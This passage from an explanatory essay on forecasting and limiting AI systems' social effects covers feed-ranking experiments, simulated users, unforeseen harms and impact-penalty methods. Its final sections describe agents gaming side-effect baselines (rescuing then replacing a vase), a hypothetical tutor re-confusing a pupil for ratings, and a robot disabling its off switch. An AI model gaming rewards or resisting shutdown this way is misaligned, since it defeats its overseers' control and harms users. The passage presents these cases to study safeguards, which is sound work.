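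Li and colleagues compared the effect of the inserted posts with that of an earlier YouTube experiment, in which researchers nudged recommendations towards news. They divided the rise in news's share of what people engaged with by the rise in its share of what they saw. The ratio was 1.36 for people on YouTube, 1.33 for simulated users shown two extra news posts and 1.11 for those shown four.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A simulated user that clicked on posts at random would score 1, because news would make up the same share of its clicks as of its feed. The version with four posts is closer to random clicking than to the people on YouTube. The two studies also covered different platforms, and one counted likes and similar actions while the other counted videos watched.

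No human study has checked the largest effect, which came from moving news to the top of the feed. There is reason to doubt its size, because people scroll through a feed, while the language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and tends to give more weight to what comes first. In the unaltered feeds, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts, and a post in first place did equally well whether or not it was news. Researchers could find out how much of the effect would occur with people by giving the language model the posts in shuffled order, with each post's position in the feed labelled.

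Li and colleagues also cite other ways such agents differ from people: their answers vary less, results can change when researchers repeat a test, and the agents tend to prefer accurate information whatever character they are playing. That preference would make a news intervention look more effective than it is. The low variation matters especially for political effects, because a small number of unusually angry users may write most of the hostile posts.

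Li and colleagues recommend publishing the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people. This is a stricter test because a modeller who already knows the result can keep adjusting prompts until the simulation matches it.

### Experiments on real feeds

Some field studies examine only what a feed shows and how people immediately react. For example, the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues found more hostility towards the other party under engagement ranking, but it did not measure whether people's attitudes changed later.

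Experiments around the 2020 US election did measure attitudes. Researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds by putting posts in chronological order, reducing reshares, demoting posts from like-minded sources or removing political advertising. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

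Later experiments did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues altered the feeds of X users for ten days and surveyed the users before and after. They targeted posts that expressed any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Showing users fewer of these posts raised their reported warmth towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

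Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. An extension in the desktop browsers of 9,386 Americans changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

- more posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- more of those posts and fewer toxic ones;
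- political posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts that supporters of both parties should find valuable;
- extra news from reliable sources.

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On average, the alternatives narrowed that gap by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown in the United States every two and a half years over recent decades. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. The version that also demoted toxic posts and the version with extra news each had a statistically significant effect on its own.

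Time spent fell by about 0.4 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.3 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. The lack of any gain in knowledge is a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' simulation, which counts engagement with news as success.

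The polarisation result is statistically fragile. The effect was 0.027 standard deviations on the standardised index combining the survey questions, which was significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues had named ten main outcomes in advance. If none had changed and all were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance that at least one reached significance. However, three did, the effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found for warmth towards the other party.

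In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied X's own ranking. In 2023 they randomly assigned active users in the United States (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They found that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

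Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts.

### Why the results differ

Users' earlier exposure to the algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. The Meta experiment with chronological order switched an algorithm off for people who had already used it. If Facebook worked as X did, that test would have found little even if the algorithm had changed people's views years earlier. The result would then mean that the effects of ranking persist after seven weeks or a few months without it, not that ranking has no effects.

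The experiments also differ in how narrowly they changed the feed. Chronological order rearranges all posts, political or not, and demoting like-minded sources pushes down friendly posts along with hostile ones. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure only to the kind of post they expected to cause the harm. A broad change may have several effects that cancel out, so its average effect is weak evidence about any one of them.

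Whether a study finds a political effect can depend on which outcome it measures. The algorithm on X changed people's opinions on current issues but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

Duration alone does not explain the pattern. The ten-day experiment found a slightly larger change than the six-month one, although it covered only one platform and used a different ranking and measure. Stray and colleagues think users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their six-month result probably reflects a settled effect. That result could still be too low, because they could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

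An effect of this size is also easy to miss. A simple comparison of two groups of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.028 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect. A study can therefore find no detectable effect even when there is one that would matter across a whole country.

The rightward shift on X reflects what its algorithm promoted in 2023, and the company has since replaced that system. Platforms also differ, so someone assessing another one can more safely assume that ranking changes whom people follow than that it produces a political shift of the same direction or size.

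### What randomising individuals misses

All these experiments assign feeds to scattered individuals. This works if each person's feed affects only that person. If it also affects others, which statisticians call interference, comparing the groups no longer gives the effect of changing the feed for everyone.

In the invented model with jibes and photographs, an experiment can miss most of the effect of ranking. Suppose everyone has the ranked feed, and after five rounds a researcher moves a few readers to a chronological one. They see 81% jibes instead of 95%, so the measured effect of ranking is 14 points. But without ranking only 10% of posts would be jibes, so the full effect is 85 points. The experiment misses the rest because both groups read the same posters, and ranking has already changed what those posters write. Between rounds 2 and 5, the measured effect shrinks while the full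 effect grows.

For a real feed, a simple formula separates the two parts:

effect on a person = d × (1 if that person has the new feed, otherwise 0) + s × (share of their contacts who have it).

Suppose a new feed directly lowers its user's polarisation by 1.5 points, as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, and spillover from other people would lower it by another 3 points (an invented figure) if everyone had the feed. In an experiment that assigns the feed to individuals, both groups have about the same share of contacts who have the new feed, so the spillover cancels out and the experiment shows a reduction of 1.5 points. Giving everyone the feed would lower polarisation by 4.5 points.

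Stray and colleagues expect spillovers to reduce polarisation, because less polarised people share less polarising posts, and because journalists and politicians may write differently if constructive posts reach more readers. Spillovers could also increase polarisation, for example if posters who lose readers for open insults switch to sarcasm that the classifier misses. If that made s +2, a feed that reduced polarisation by 1.5 points in the experiment would raise it by half a point after launch.

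### Randomising whole communities

Cluster randomisation gives the new feed to everyone in some communities and to nobody in others. Most of a person's contacts then have the same feed, so the comparison includes spillover as well as the direct effect. Where there are no natural communities, researchers can divide the network into groups of users with many links within each group and few between groups.

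Some contacts will always be in other groups. If a share q of each person's contacts is in their own group, the experiment measures

d + q × s.

Contacts in other groups are about equally likely to have the new feed in either case, so their effects cancel out. With q = 0.8, d = −1.5 and s = −3, the result is −3.9, much closer to the full −4.5 than the individual experiment's result. Researchers can estimate q from the network and correct for the remaining gap if spillovers grow in proportion to the share of contacts who have the new feed.

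A two-stage version separates d from s. In some communities nobody gets the new feed, in some half the members get it, and in others everyone does. Comparing people with and without the new feed in the half-treated communities gives d. Comparing the people without it in those communities with people in untreated communities isolates the spillover, s, since neither group has the new feed.

These designs need many communities, because people in the same community tend to resemble each other and add less information than people from different ones would. They also need to run long enough for posters to notice what has changed. A week-long test might find almost no spillover because nobody has changed how they write yet.

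Even testing the feed on whole communities cannot capture how people who write for the entire country would respond. A senator whose audience is half on the old feed and half on the new has less reason to change her tone than if all her readers had switched. Launching the feed in one country before another would capture more of this response, but there are few countries to compare, and their politics differ in many other ways.

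A simulation could help estimate this last part. An assessor could first give the new feed to 1% of the simulated users, check that the effect matches the one found in a field experiment on individuals, and then give the feed to all of them. The result for all users would still be a forecast, because a model can predict the direct effect correctly and still be wrong about how senators respond.

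## Estimating what the list has missed

An assessor can model and test only the effects on the list. Some entries may name only a kind of effect, such as "pupils will treat each other differently", and other kinds may be missing. Decision theory has ways to allow for effects nobody has thought of, and statistics has a way to estimate how much the list has missed.

### Why probability needs the list first

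Suppose the tutoring company plans to switch the tutor off at nine each evening, and an assessor wants to know what a pupil who is still stuck will do. The assessor thinks of two outcomes, and gives a probability of 0.75 to the pupil messaging a classmate and 0.25 to the pupil waiting to ask the teacher, which is odds of 3 to 1. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves none for any other outcome.

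More evidence will not fix this. The standard Bayesian rule for learning that E is true is

new P(A) = P(A and E) ÷ P(E).

If A starts with a probability of zero, the top of the fraction is zero whatever E is. Evidence can shift probability among the listed outcomes, but it cannot give any to an outcome that had none. An assessor who is unaware of A has not assigned it any probability, not even zero, so the formula cannot be applied to it.

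The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that the set of possibilities in the Bayesian model can only shrink, while real discoveries expand it. Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of.

### "Something not listed"

One solution is to add an entry for "something not listed", which philosophers call a catch-all. The assessor might give it 0.2 and divide the other 0.8 between the classmate and the teacher. If the assessor then realises that a pupil could open a different chatbot, they can move perhaps 0.15 from the catch-all to that outcome and leave 0.05 for anything else, without breaking the ordinary rules of probability.

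The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all, meaning every possibility not on the list, is well defined, because someone who cannot describe all the possibilities has no clear idea of what "every possibility" includes. They concede that this objection may prove too much, since people have beliefs about many things they cannot define precisely. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the objection and argues that orthodox Bayesianism is particularly well suited to handling the discovery of unlisted possibilities.

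A catch-all also predicts nothing in particular, so evidence rarely shows whether 0.2 is too high or too low. If pupils message classmates, there should be more messages after nine, but nobody can say what to look for if they do "something else". The catch-all should grow, however, when nothing on the list fits the evidence, for example if pupils are getting stuck but neither messages nor questions to teachers increase.

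### Keeping the old odds

Karni and Vierø's method does not need a catch-all. Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, is that discovering a new possibility leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged:

new P(A) ÷ new P(B) = old P(A) ÷ old P(B).

Suppose the assessor has no catch-all, then thinks of the other chatbot and gives it a probability of 0.2. The assessor divides the remaining 0.8 in a ratio of 3 to 1, giving the classmate 0.6 and the teacher 0.2. The rule is "reverse" because ordinary learning undoes it. If the school blocks all other chatbots, the assessor rules out the new outcome and returns to 0.75 for the classmate and 0.25 for the teacher.

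Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The main one is that if two plans would turn out equally well under a new possibility, discovering that possibility should not change which plan a person prefers. Karni and Vierø admit that their theory does not supply the 0.2, but reply that the ordinary Bayesian model doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the assessor still needs a number.

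The main objection is that discovering a new option can also change the odds between the old ones. A classmate and a chatbot can both answer the same evening, so the chatbot may mostly attract pupils who would otherwise have messaged a classmate. A pupil who was content to wait for the teacher will probably still wait. The probabilities would then be 0.55 for the classmate, 0.25 for the teacher and 0.2 for the chatbot, and the odds of classmate to teacher would fall from 3:1 to 2.2:1.

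Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who sees their partner, supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility changes the odds between the old ones, making an affair less likely relative to the two simply being warm friends.

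Defenders of the rule can say that the person first became aware of the party, which did not change the odds, and then drew a conclusion from it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) likewise treats beliefs after a discovery as the result of both wider awareness and ordinary updating. Steele and Stefánsson consider the two-step account artificial because nothing prompts the second step. They accept that the old odds should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on them.

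An assessor can therefore start with the old odds and ask whether the discovery favours one of the old outcomes. The discovery may even rule one out, which Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for in a more general version of the theory. No rule settles every case, and the philosopher Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that his field still has no satisfactory account of such changes in belief.

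### The Good–Turing estimate

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to someone who draws objects one at a time and sometimes draws a new kind. A series of incident reports resembles these draws and can supply the number that Karni and Vierø's theory does not specify.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). They wanted to estimate what statisticians now call the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds that a sample does not contain. For n independent reports, the estimate is

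chance that the next report is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ n.

With 200 reports and 14 kinds seen once, the chance is 14/200, or 7%.

To see why kinds seen once matter, we can take out one of the 200 reports and treat it as the next to arrive. It would be a surprise only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind. That is true of 14 of the 200 reports.

The 7% applies to each new report. If it is correct, the chance that the next ten reports include at least one unseen kind is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. So the list can be incomplete even when the figure is small.

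The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its average squared error at about 0.61/n in the least favourable case, where n is the number of reports. With 200 reports, the typical error is then about 5.5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many reports. The relative error can be much larger when the chance being estimated is very small. An estimate of 0.1% could be within one percentage point of the truth and still be ten times too low. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about how common the different kinds are, no estimator is sure to get the ratio of estimate to truth right, even with unlimited data.

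The 7% is the combined probability of all the unseen kinds, so it doesn't show how many there are or how likely each one is. There could be ten with a probability of 0.7% each, or 700 with a probability of 0.01% each. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that existing results on the missing mass cover only this total, not the probability of any single unseen outcome. The formula also ignores severity, so a tutor that misspells a pupil's name counts as much as one that teaches a whole country a false history.

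The estimate depends on how finely the assessor sorts the reports. If the assessor files all 14 one-off kinds under broad headings that already contain other reports, such as "harm to education", the estimate falls to zero even though nobody has learned anything new.

### Why incident databases break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the reports are independent random draws from a single fixed distribution. A database of AI incidents is unlikely to meet any part of this assumption.

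Archives record newsworthy events more often than gradual changes, so reports are not a random sample of harms. Suppose that a fifth of cases of harm are of kinds that nobody reports, and that the formula correctly gives 7% for the rest. The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 26%.

One report can also lead to another, which can lower the estimate. Suppose a second newspaper copies seven of the stories that had been the only ones of their kind. There are now 207 reports and seven kinds seen once, so the estimate falls from 7% to 3.4%, although there have been no new incidents.

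The mix of harms also changes with the users and the product. Reports about adults using chatbots at work are little help in predicting how an AI tutor might harm ten-year-olds, and new products can cause new kinds of harm.

For such a database, 7% is at best the chance that the next report, gathered and sorted in the same way, will need a new heading. A high figure is good evidence that the list is incomplete, unless the headings are absurdly narrow, but a low figure is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because it excludes everything that nobody reports. An assessor who uses 7% as the tutor's catch-all also assumes that the tutor will cause harms in the same proportions as the systems in the database.

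### How well people have foreseen social effects

The record of past forecasts can also help estimate how much a list will miss. Governments and researchers have tried systematically for decades to foresee the effects of technology. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) quotes Joe Coates's 1976 definition of technology assessment, which emphasises consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The studies below mostly graded published predictions, not formal assessments.

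*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little, if any.

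Other studies report anything from near-total failure to great success, partly because they use such different standards:

- Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half counted as good and timely, which meant that they had to arrive before the end of the century.
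- The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a verdict on H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations*. About 80% of its predictions were at least partly right.
- The blogger Dan Luu graded several futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil 7%.
- ECRI, which evaluates medical technology, got 15 of 20 early predictions right, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The standard was ECRI's own later forecasts, so the score partly measures whether ECRI still agreed with itself.

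These percentages do not show that Wells was a better forecaster than Kurzweil. "At least partly right" is a generous test, and a prediction with several parts has several chances to pass it.

Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, also looked for what forecasters had missed, which makes their study more informative. With a group of students, they collected 244 predictions from *Wired*, the *New York Times* and other publications, mostly from 1993 to 1995. They concluded that the successes far outweighed the omissions. People had foreseen that the Internet would make society more global and empower special-interest groups, and that shoppers would buy books and airline tickets online.

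Forecasters expected people to email friends and family, but nobody predicted the financial crisis of the US Postal Service. They expected online shopping, but not the enormous success of parcel delivery companies. In both cases they foresaw what people would do but missed the next step, its effect on another business. They also said almost nothing about chat, and their only prediction about spam was that software would control it.

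Even this list of omissions is incomplete. In 2002, Book and Frontani could not list the ranked social media feed among the things forecasters had missed, because Facebook did not exist yet.

### Predicting size and timing

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists could predict how far a given measure would move and when, which is a narrower skill than thinking of the category in the first place. The organisers chose 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They gave 86 teams 39 months of past data, and in May 2020 the teams began forecasting the measures month by month for a year.

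Each team's score was its average error divided by the average error that always predicting no change from the previous month would have produced in the past data. The scientists' average score was worse than 1 on nine of the 12 measures. The test was harsh because almost all the past data predated the pandemic.

The organisers also compared the scientists with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line. The scientists were significantly better than the public on four measures, but they beat all three methods on only one. In a second round six months later, with more data, they beat all three on five measures. On polarisation, however, their errors were about twice those of the straight line.

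Scientists made more accurate forecasts when they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. There is often little past data on a new technology, and none of these forecasts was about the effect of a particular technology. An assessor predicting how much an AI tutor will change pupils' friendships therefore has a harder task than these scientists had.

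### Vague predictions and easy hits

A forecaster can name the right category and be wrong about everything else, so an assessor should grade the category, form, size and timing of a prediction separately. The figures here are invented:

| Part | Prediction about the tutor | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Category | It will affect how pupils write | Almost nothing |
| Form | More essays will share one structure | Structures stay as varied as before |
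| Size | The commonest structure will go from 20% to 40% of essays | It reaches only 25% |
| Timing | This will happen within two school years | It takes six |

The claims in Book and Frontani's collection range from vague to easily tested. One heading is that the Internet will transform the economy, which any large change in business would confirm. Sales figures could disprove one of the predictions, that 5% of all retail purchases would take place online by the end of the decade.

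Predictions in vague categories can come true without any foresight. Suppose that nine in ten widely used technologies change how people treat each other. Someone who predicts "social effects" every time will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the technologies. One check is to show the predictions for the tutor to people who know what happened with a different product, such as a video game. If the predictions seem to fit the game just as well, they reflect little knowledge of the tutor.

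A long list can also produce hits just because it is long, so an assessor should count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a team lists 100 effects of a product before launch. Five years later, researchers have found 16 effects, 12 of them on the list. The team foresaw 75% of the known effects, but only 12% of its entries came true.

The four effects the list missed provide a starting value for the probability of the next catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin in which people base this probability on their past experience of limited awareness. Using that approach, the team would expect its next list to miss about a quarter of the product's effects. The true share is probably higher, because researchers may not have found every effect of the old product. Generous grading would hide the problem. If the team's list had included "social effects"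 and the graders had accepted that as a match for the four missed effects, the share would have fallen from a quarter to zero.

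## Choosing safeguards that do not depend on naming the harm

A team that expects its list of a product's effects to miss a quarter of them still has to decide whether to release the product. So does an assessor who is sure that a tutoring chatbot will change how pupils treat each other but can't say how. Neither can calculate an ordinary expected value, because that requires a probability and a value for every outcome. They can still compare how badly each option could turn out and choose safeguards that work against many harms at once.

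### Deciding by the largest regret

Suppose the tutoring company can release its tutor to every school, start with a few schools and expand in stages, or not release it at all. The assessor cannot name the harm, only grade it as absent, mild or severe. These invented payoffs combine the benefits to pupils with any harm:

| Option | Effect absent | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 4 | −40 |
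| Staged release | 7 | 5 | −5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that means not releasing the tutor, even if a harmless tutor were worth a thousand points, because only the worst cases count.

Minimax regret also counts missed benefits. The regret of an option is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If the effect is severe, the best choice is no release, so full release has a regret of 40. If the effect is absent, the best choice is full release, so no release has a regret of 10.

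| Option | Regret if absent | If mild | If severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Staged release | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No release | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is staged release.

An assessor willing to use probabilities might disagree with the regret rule. If the effect can only be absent or severe, and p is the chance that it is severe, the expected payoff is 10 − 50p for full release and 7 − 12p for staged release. Full release does better when p is below 3/38, or about 7.9%. At 2%, following the regret rule would lower the expected payoff by 2.24 points.

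That threshold depends heavily on the −40, which is a guess, since nobody can measure a harm they cannot name:

| Payoff of full release if severe | Full release does better if the chance of a severe effect is below |
|---|---|
| −10 | 37.5% |
| −40 | 7.9% |
| −400 | 0.75% |
| −4,000 | 0.075% |

Two people who agree on every other number could therefore have thresholds that differ by a factor of about 500.

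Minimax regret is much less sensitive to this guess. It picks staged release whenever a severe effect would lose more than 5 points under full release, whether the loss is 6 or 4,000. But it depends on another guess, that staging would limit the loss to 5. If the loss under staged release were 11, the rule would switch to no release. That could happen with an effect that spreads beyond the first schools, such as an essay style that examiners come to expect from everyone.

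Adding an option can also reverse the rule's ranking of two others. Suppose the company could instead sell a course that repairs the damage done by other chatbots, with payoffs of −5, −2 and 8. The best payoff in the severe case rises from 0 to 8. The largest regrets become 48 for full release, 13 for staged release, 10 for no release and 15 for the course. The rule now ranks no release above staged release, although their payoffs have not changed and the course is not chosen. An assessor who uses minimax regret should check whether removing a rejected option changes the answer.

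### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, varies many assumptions at once. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the aim is to use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The method is for deep uncertainty, which RAND defines as a situation where people do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Planners use it for water supplies, energy and coastal areas.

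*Climate-related Decision Making Under Uncertainty* contrasts robust decision making, in which analysts look for the futures where a policy would fail, with "predict then act", in which they choose the best policy for their best-guess future.

For the tutor, an assessor could count a plan as failing if its expected payoff is more than 3 points below that of the best option. Let S be the loss from a severe effect under staged release. As long as staging does not make the harm worse, staged release is never more than 3 points behind full release. It is more than 3 points behind no release when

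p > 10 ÷ (7 + S).

With S = 5, staged release fails only if the chance of a severe effect is above 83%. That threshold falls to 37% with S = 20 and 11% with S = 80. The plan is vulnerable if severe harm is fairly likely and staging contains it poorly. The company could respond by starting with fewer schools or waiting longer between stages.

Combining benefits and harms into one number hides a choice about how much each matters. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method as working with several objectives as well as many scenarios. An assessor could use it to report effects on exam results and on friendships separately, so that schools can weigh them.

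In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a rule often paired with this method. Roughly, the rule is to choose a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. One challenge they discuss is whether the rule seems plausible only because it implicitly relies on probabilities.

The tutor example shows how that could happen. Suppose the assessor tests five values of p, from 10% to 50%, with four values of S. If S is 5, 10, 15 or 20, staged release does well enough in 17 of the 20 combinations. If S is 5, 20, 80 or 320, it does so in only nine. Someone who counts successes treats each combination as equally likely, so the spacing of the values has the same effect as a choice of probabilities. The assessor can avoid this by describing the futures in which the plan fails instead of counting them.

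### The value of waiting to learn

Staged release also lets the company learn from the first schools before deciding about the rest, an advantage the payoff table leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar choice about developing wild land. Development is irreversible, and people may learn later how much the undeveloped land was worth to them. Preserving it for now therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

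In the tutor example, suppose the chance of a severe effect is 5%, below the 7.9% threshold. Releasing the tutor everywhere now has an expected payoff of 7.5. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the payoff of a harmless tutor from 10 to 9, and that a pilot study during that year would reveal any severe effect. The company would then release the tutor only if it were harmless, for an expected payoff of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. If the company waited a year and released the tutor without learning anything, the expected payoff would be 6.55. The information therefore adds 2 points, which is more than the 0.95 lost by waiting.

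Real pilots miss some effects. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the pilot has at least a 48% chance of detecting a severe one. A one-year pilot in a few schools might reach that threshold if the effect is that pupils can no longer start a problem alone. It probably would not if the effect is a loss of variety across a country's essays, which can go unnoticed in a small trial or even look like a gain.

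Reversibility matters just as much. If the company could undo a severe effect at a total loss of only 2 points, releasing the tutor now would be worth 9.4, and there would be no reason to wait. Some measures preserve the ability to change course without anyone knowing which harm to expect:

- Schools sign contracts for one year at a time.
- Teachers set some homework without the tutor, so that pupils and staff keep the habit of managing without it.
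- The company keeps the previous version ready to run, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.
- Neighbouring schools use different tutors, so that one company's habits do not become everyone's.

These measures make it easier to stop the cause of a harm, but they do not necessarily undo the harm. Going back to last year's software will not repair two pupils' friendship. Safeguards can also be irreversible. A school that redesigns its exams to be handwritten under supervision will not get back the money it spent if the effect it feared never appears.

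### Penalising changes in general

Engineers have tried to build similar caution into the system itself, so that it avoids disruptive actions without a list of them. One method, attainable utility preservation, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It changes the reward for taking action a in state s to

R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ scale,

where

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| and scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

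R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the total reward the system could still earn if it pursued some other goal i as well as possible from then on, so the penalty measures how much an action changes the system's ability to pursue those other goals. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For example, a factory robot that does nothing could still earn 10 points on one other goal and 6 on another. If it breaks a machine, those figures become 4 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so with the paper's default λ of 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29 points.

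The other goals don't have to include the one people care about. Spilled paint interferes with any goal that requires a clean floor, so even randomly generated goals can show that spilling it is disruptive. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that one was enough in a larger simulation.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, a robot about to be switched off could disable its switch without a penalty, since staying on increases what it can do. Weighting the penalty too heavily stops the robot from working. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, so the robot can no longer pursue any other goal and the scaled penalty is 1. With a penalty weight of λ, the adjusted reward is 1 − λ, and the robot never finishes its task when λ is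 above 1.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced alongside their work on baselines, considers which states of the world the system can still reach. The penalty is the average over all states x of

max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x now, 0).

Suppose a room can be in ten arrangements, all within reach if the robot does nothing. Pushing a box into a corner leaves four within reach, so the penalty is 0.6. Sliding it along the wall leaves nine, so the penalty is 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, would give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

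The choice of baseline also creates incentives. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken in the baseline. A tutor with the same baseline could gain by teaching a pupil fractions, collecting a five-star rating and then confusing the pupil again.

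Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but doing nothing may be a poor standard. If a system is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash. The system gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

### Choosing among the good options at random

Theorems about partial objectives suggest another safeguard: optimising less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety institute MIRI, proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer. Her motivating example was a system whose objective was to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it caused a crash.

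A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the answers human tutors give. It ranks them by the proxy objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how common each was to begin with. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if hidden effects can only be harmful,

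average hidden cost ≤ (average hidden cost of ordinary actions) ÷ q.

If ordinary actions do 0.001 points of harm on average, actions sampled from the top 5% do at most 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02 points on average. Suppose one of 1,000 equally common answers does 1 point of harm and the others do none. If the harmful answer is among the best 50 by star rating, the quantilizer picks it one time in 50, so the average harm is 0.02 points. A system that always picks the top-rated answer might pick the harmful one every time, which would raise the average to 1 point.

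Hidden benefits can break the guarantee because they offset harms in the average. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 answers each do 10 points of harm, and another 50 each do 9.98 points of good that the rating misses. The average net harm is still 0.001 points. But if the 50 harmful answers get the highest ratings, the quantilizer always picks one of them and does 10 points of harm. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only copying the ordinary actions exactly gives any guarantee.

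A long series of choices weakens the guarantee too. If a tutor quantilizes each of ten messages separately with q = 0.05, a particular sequence of messages can be up to 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) times as likely as it was among human tutors. The bound then provides almost no assurance about a harm that depends on the whole conversation.

Carey tested quantilizers on versions of three games in which the proxy reward differed from the real aim. The quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the proxy in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in a game with a hopping robot, where the version with q = 0.01 did well.

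*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Records of good human teaching might provide one for the tutor, but a company would want its product to do things that no teacher does.

Weaker optimisation also makes a system less useful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind does not expect the safety benefit to justify this loss, because weaker optimisation restricts all of a system's planning. The paper also discusses training a system only on near-term outcomes, which avoids rewarding long-range schemes and does not hurt short-term performance. That would remove a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes to get later clicks, although the short-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation still changed them as a side effect.

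### How well these methods suit social effects

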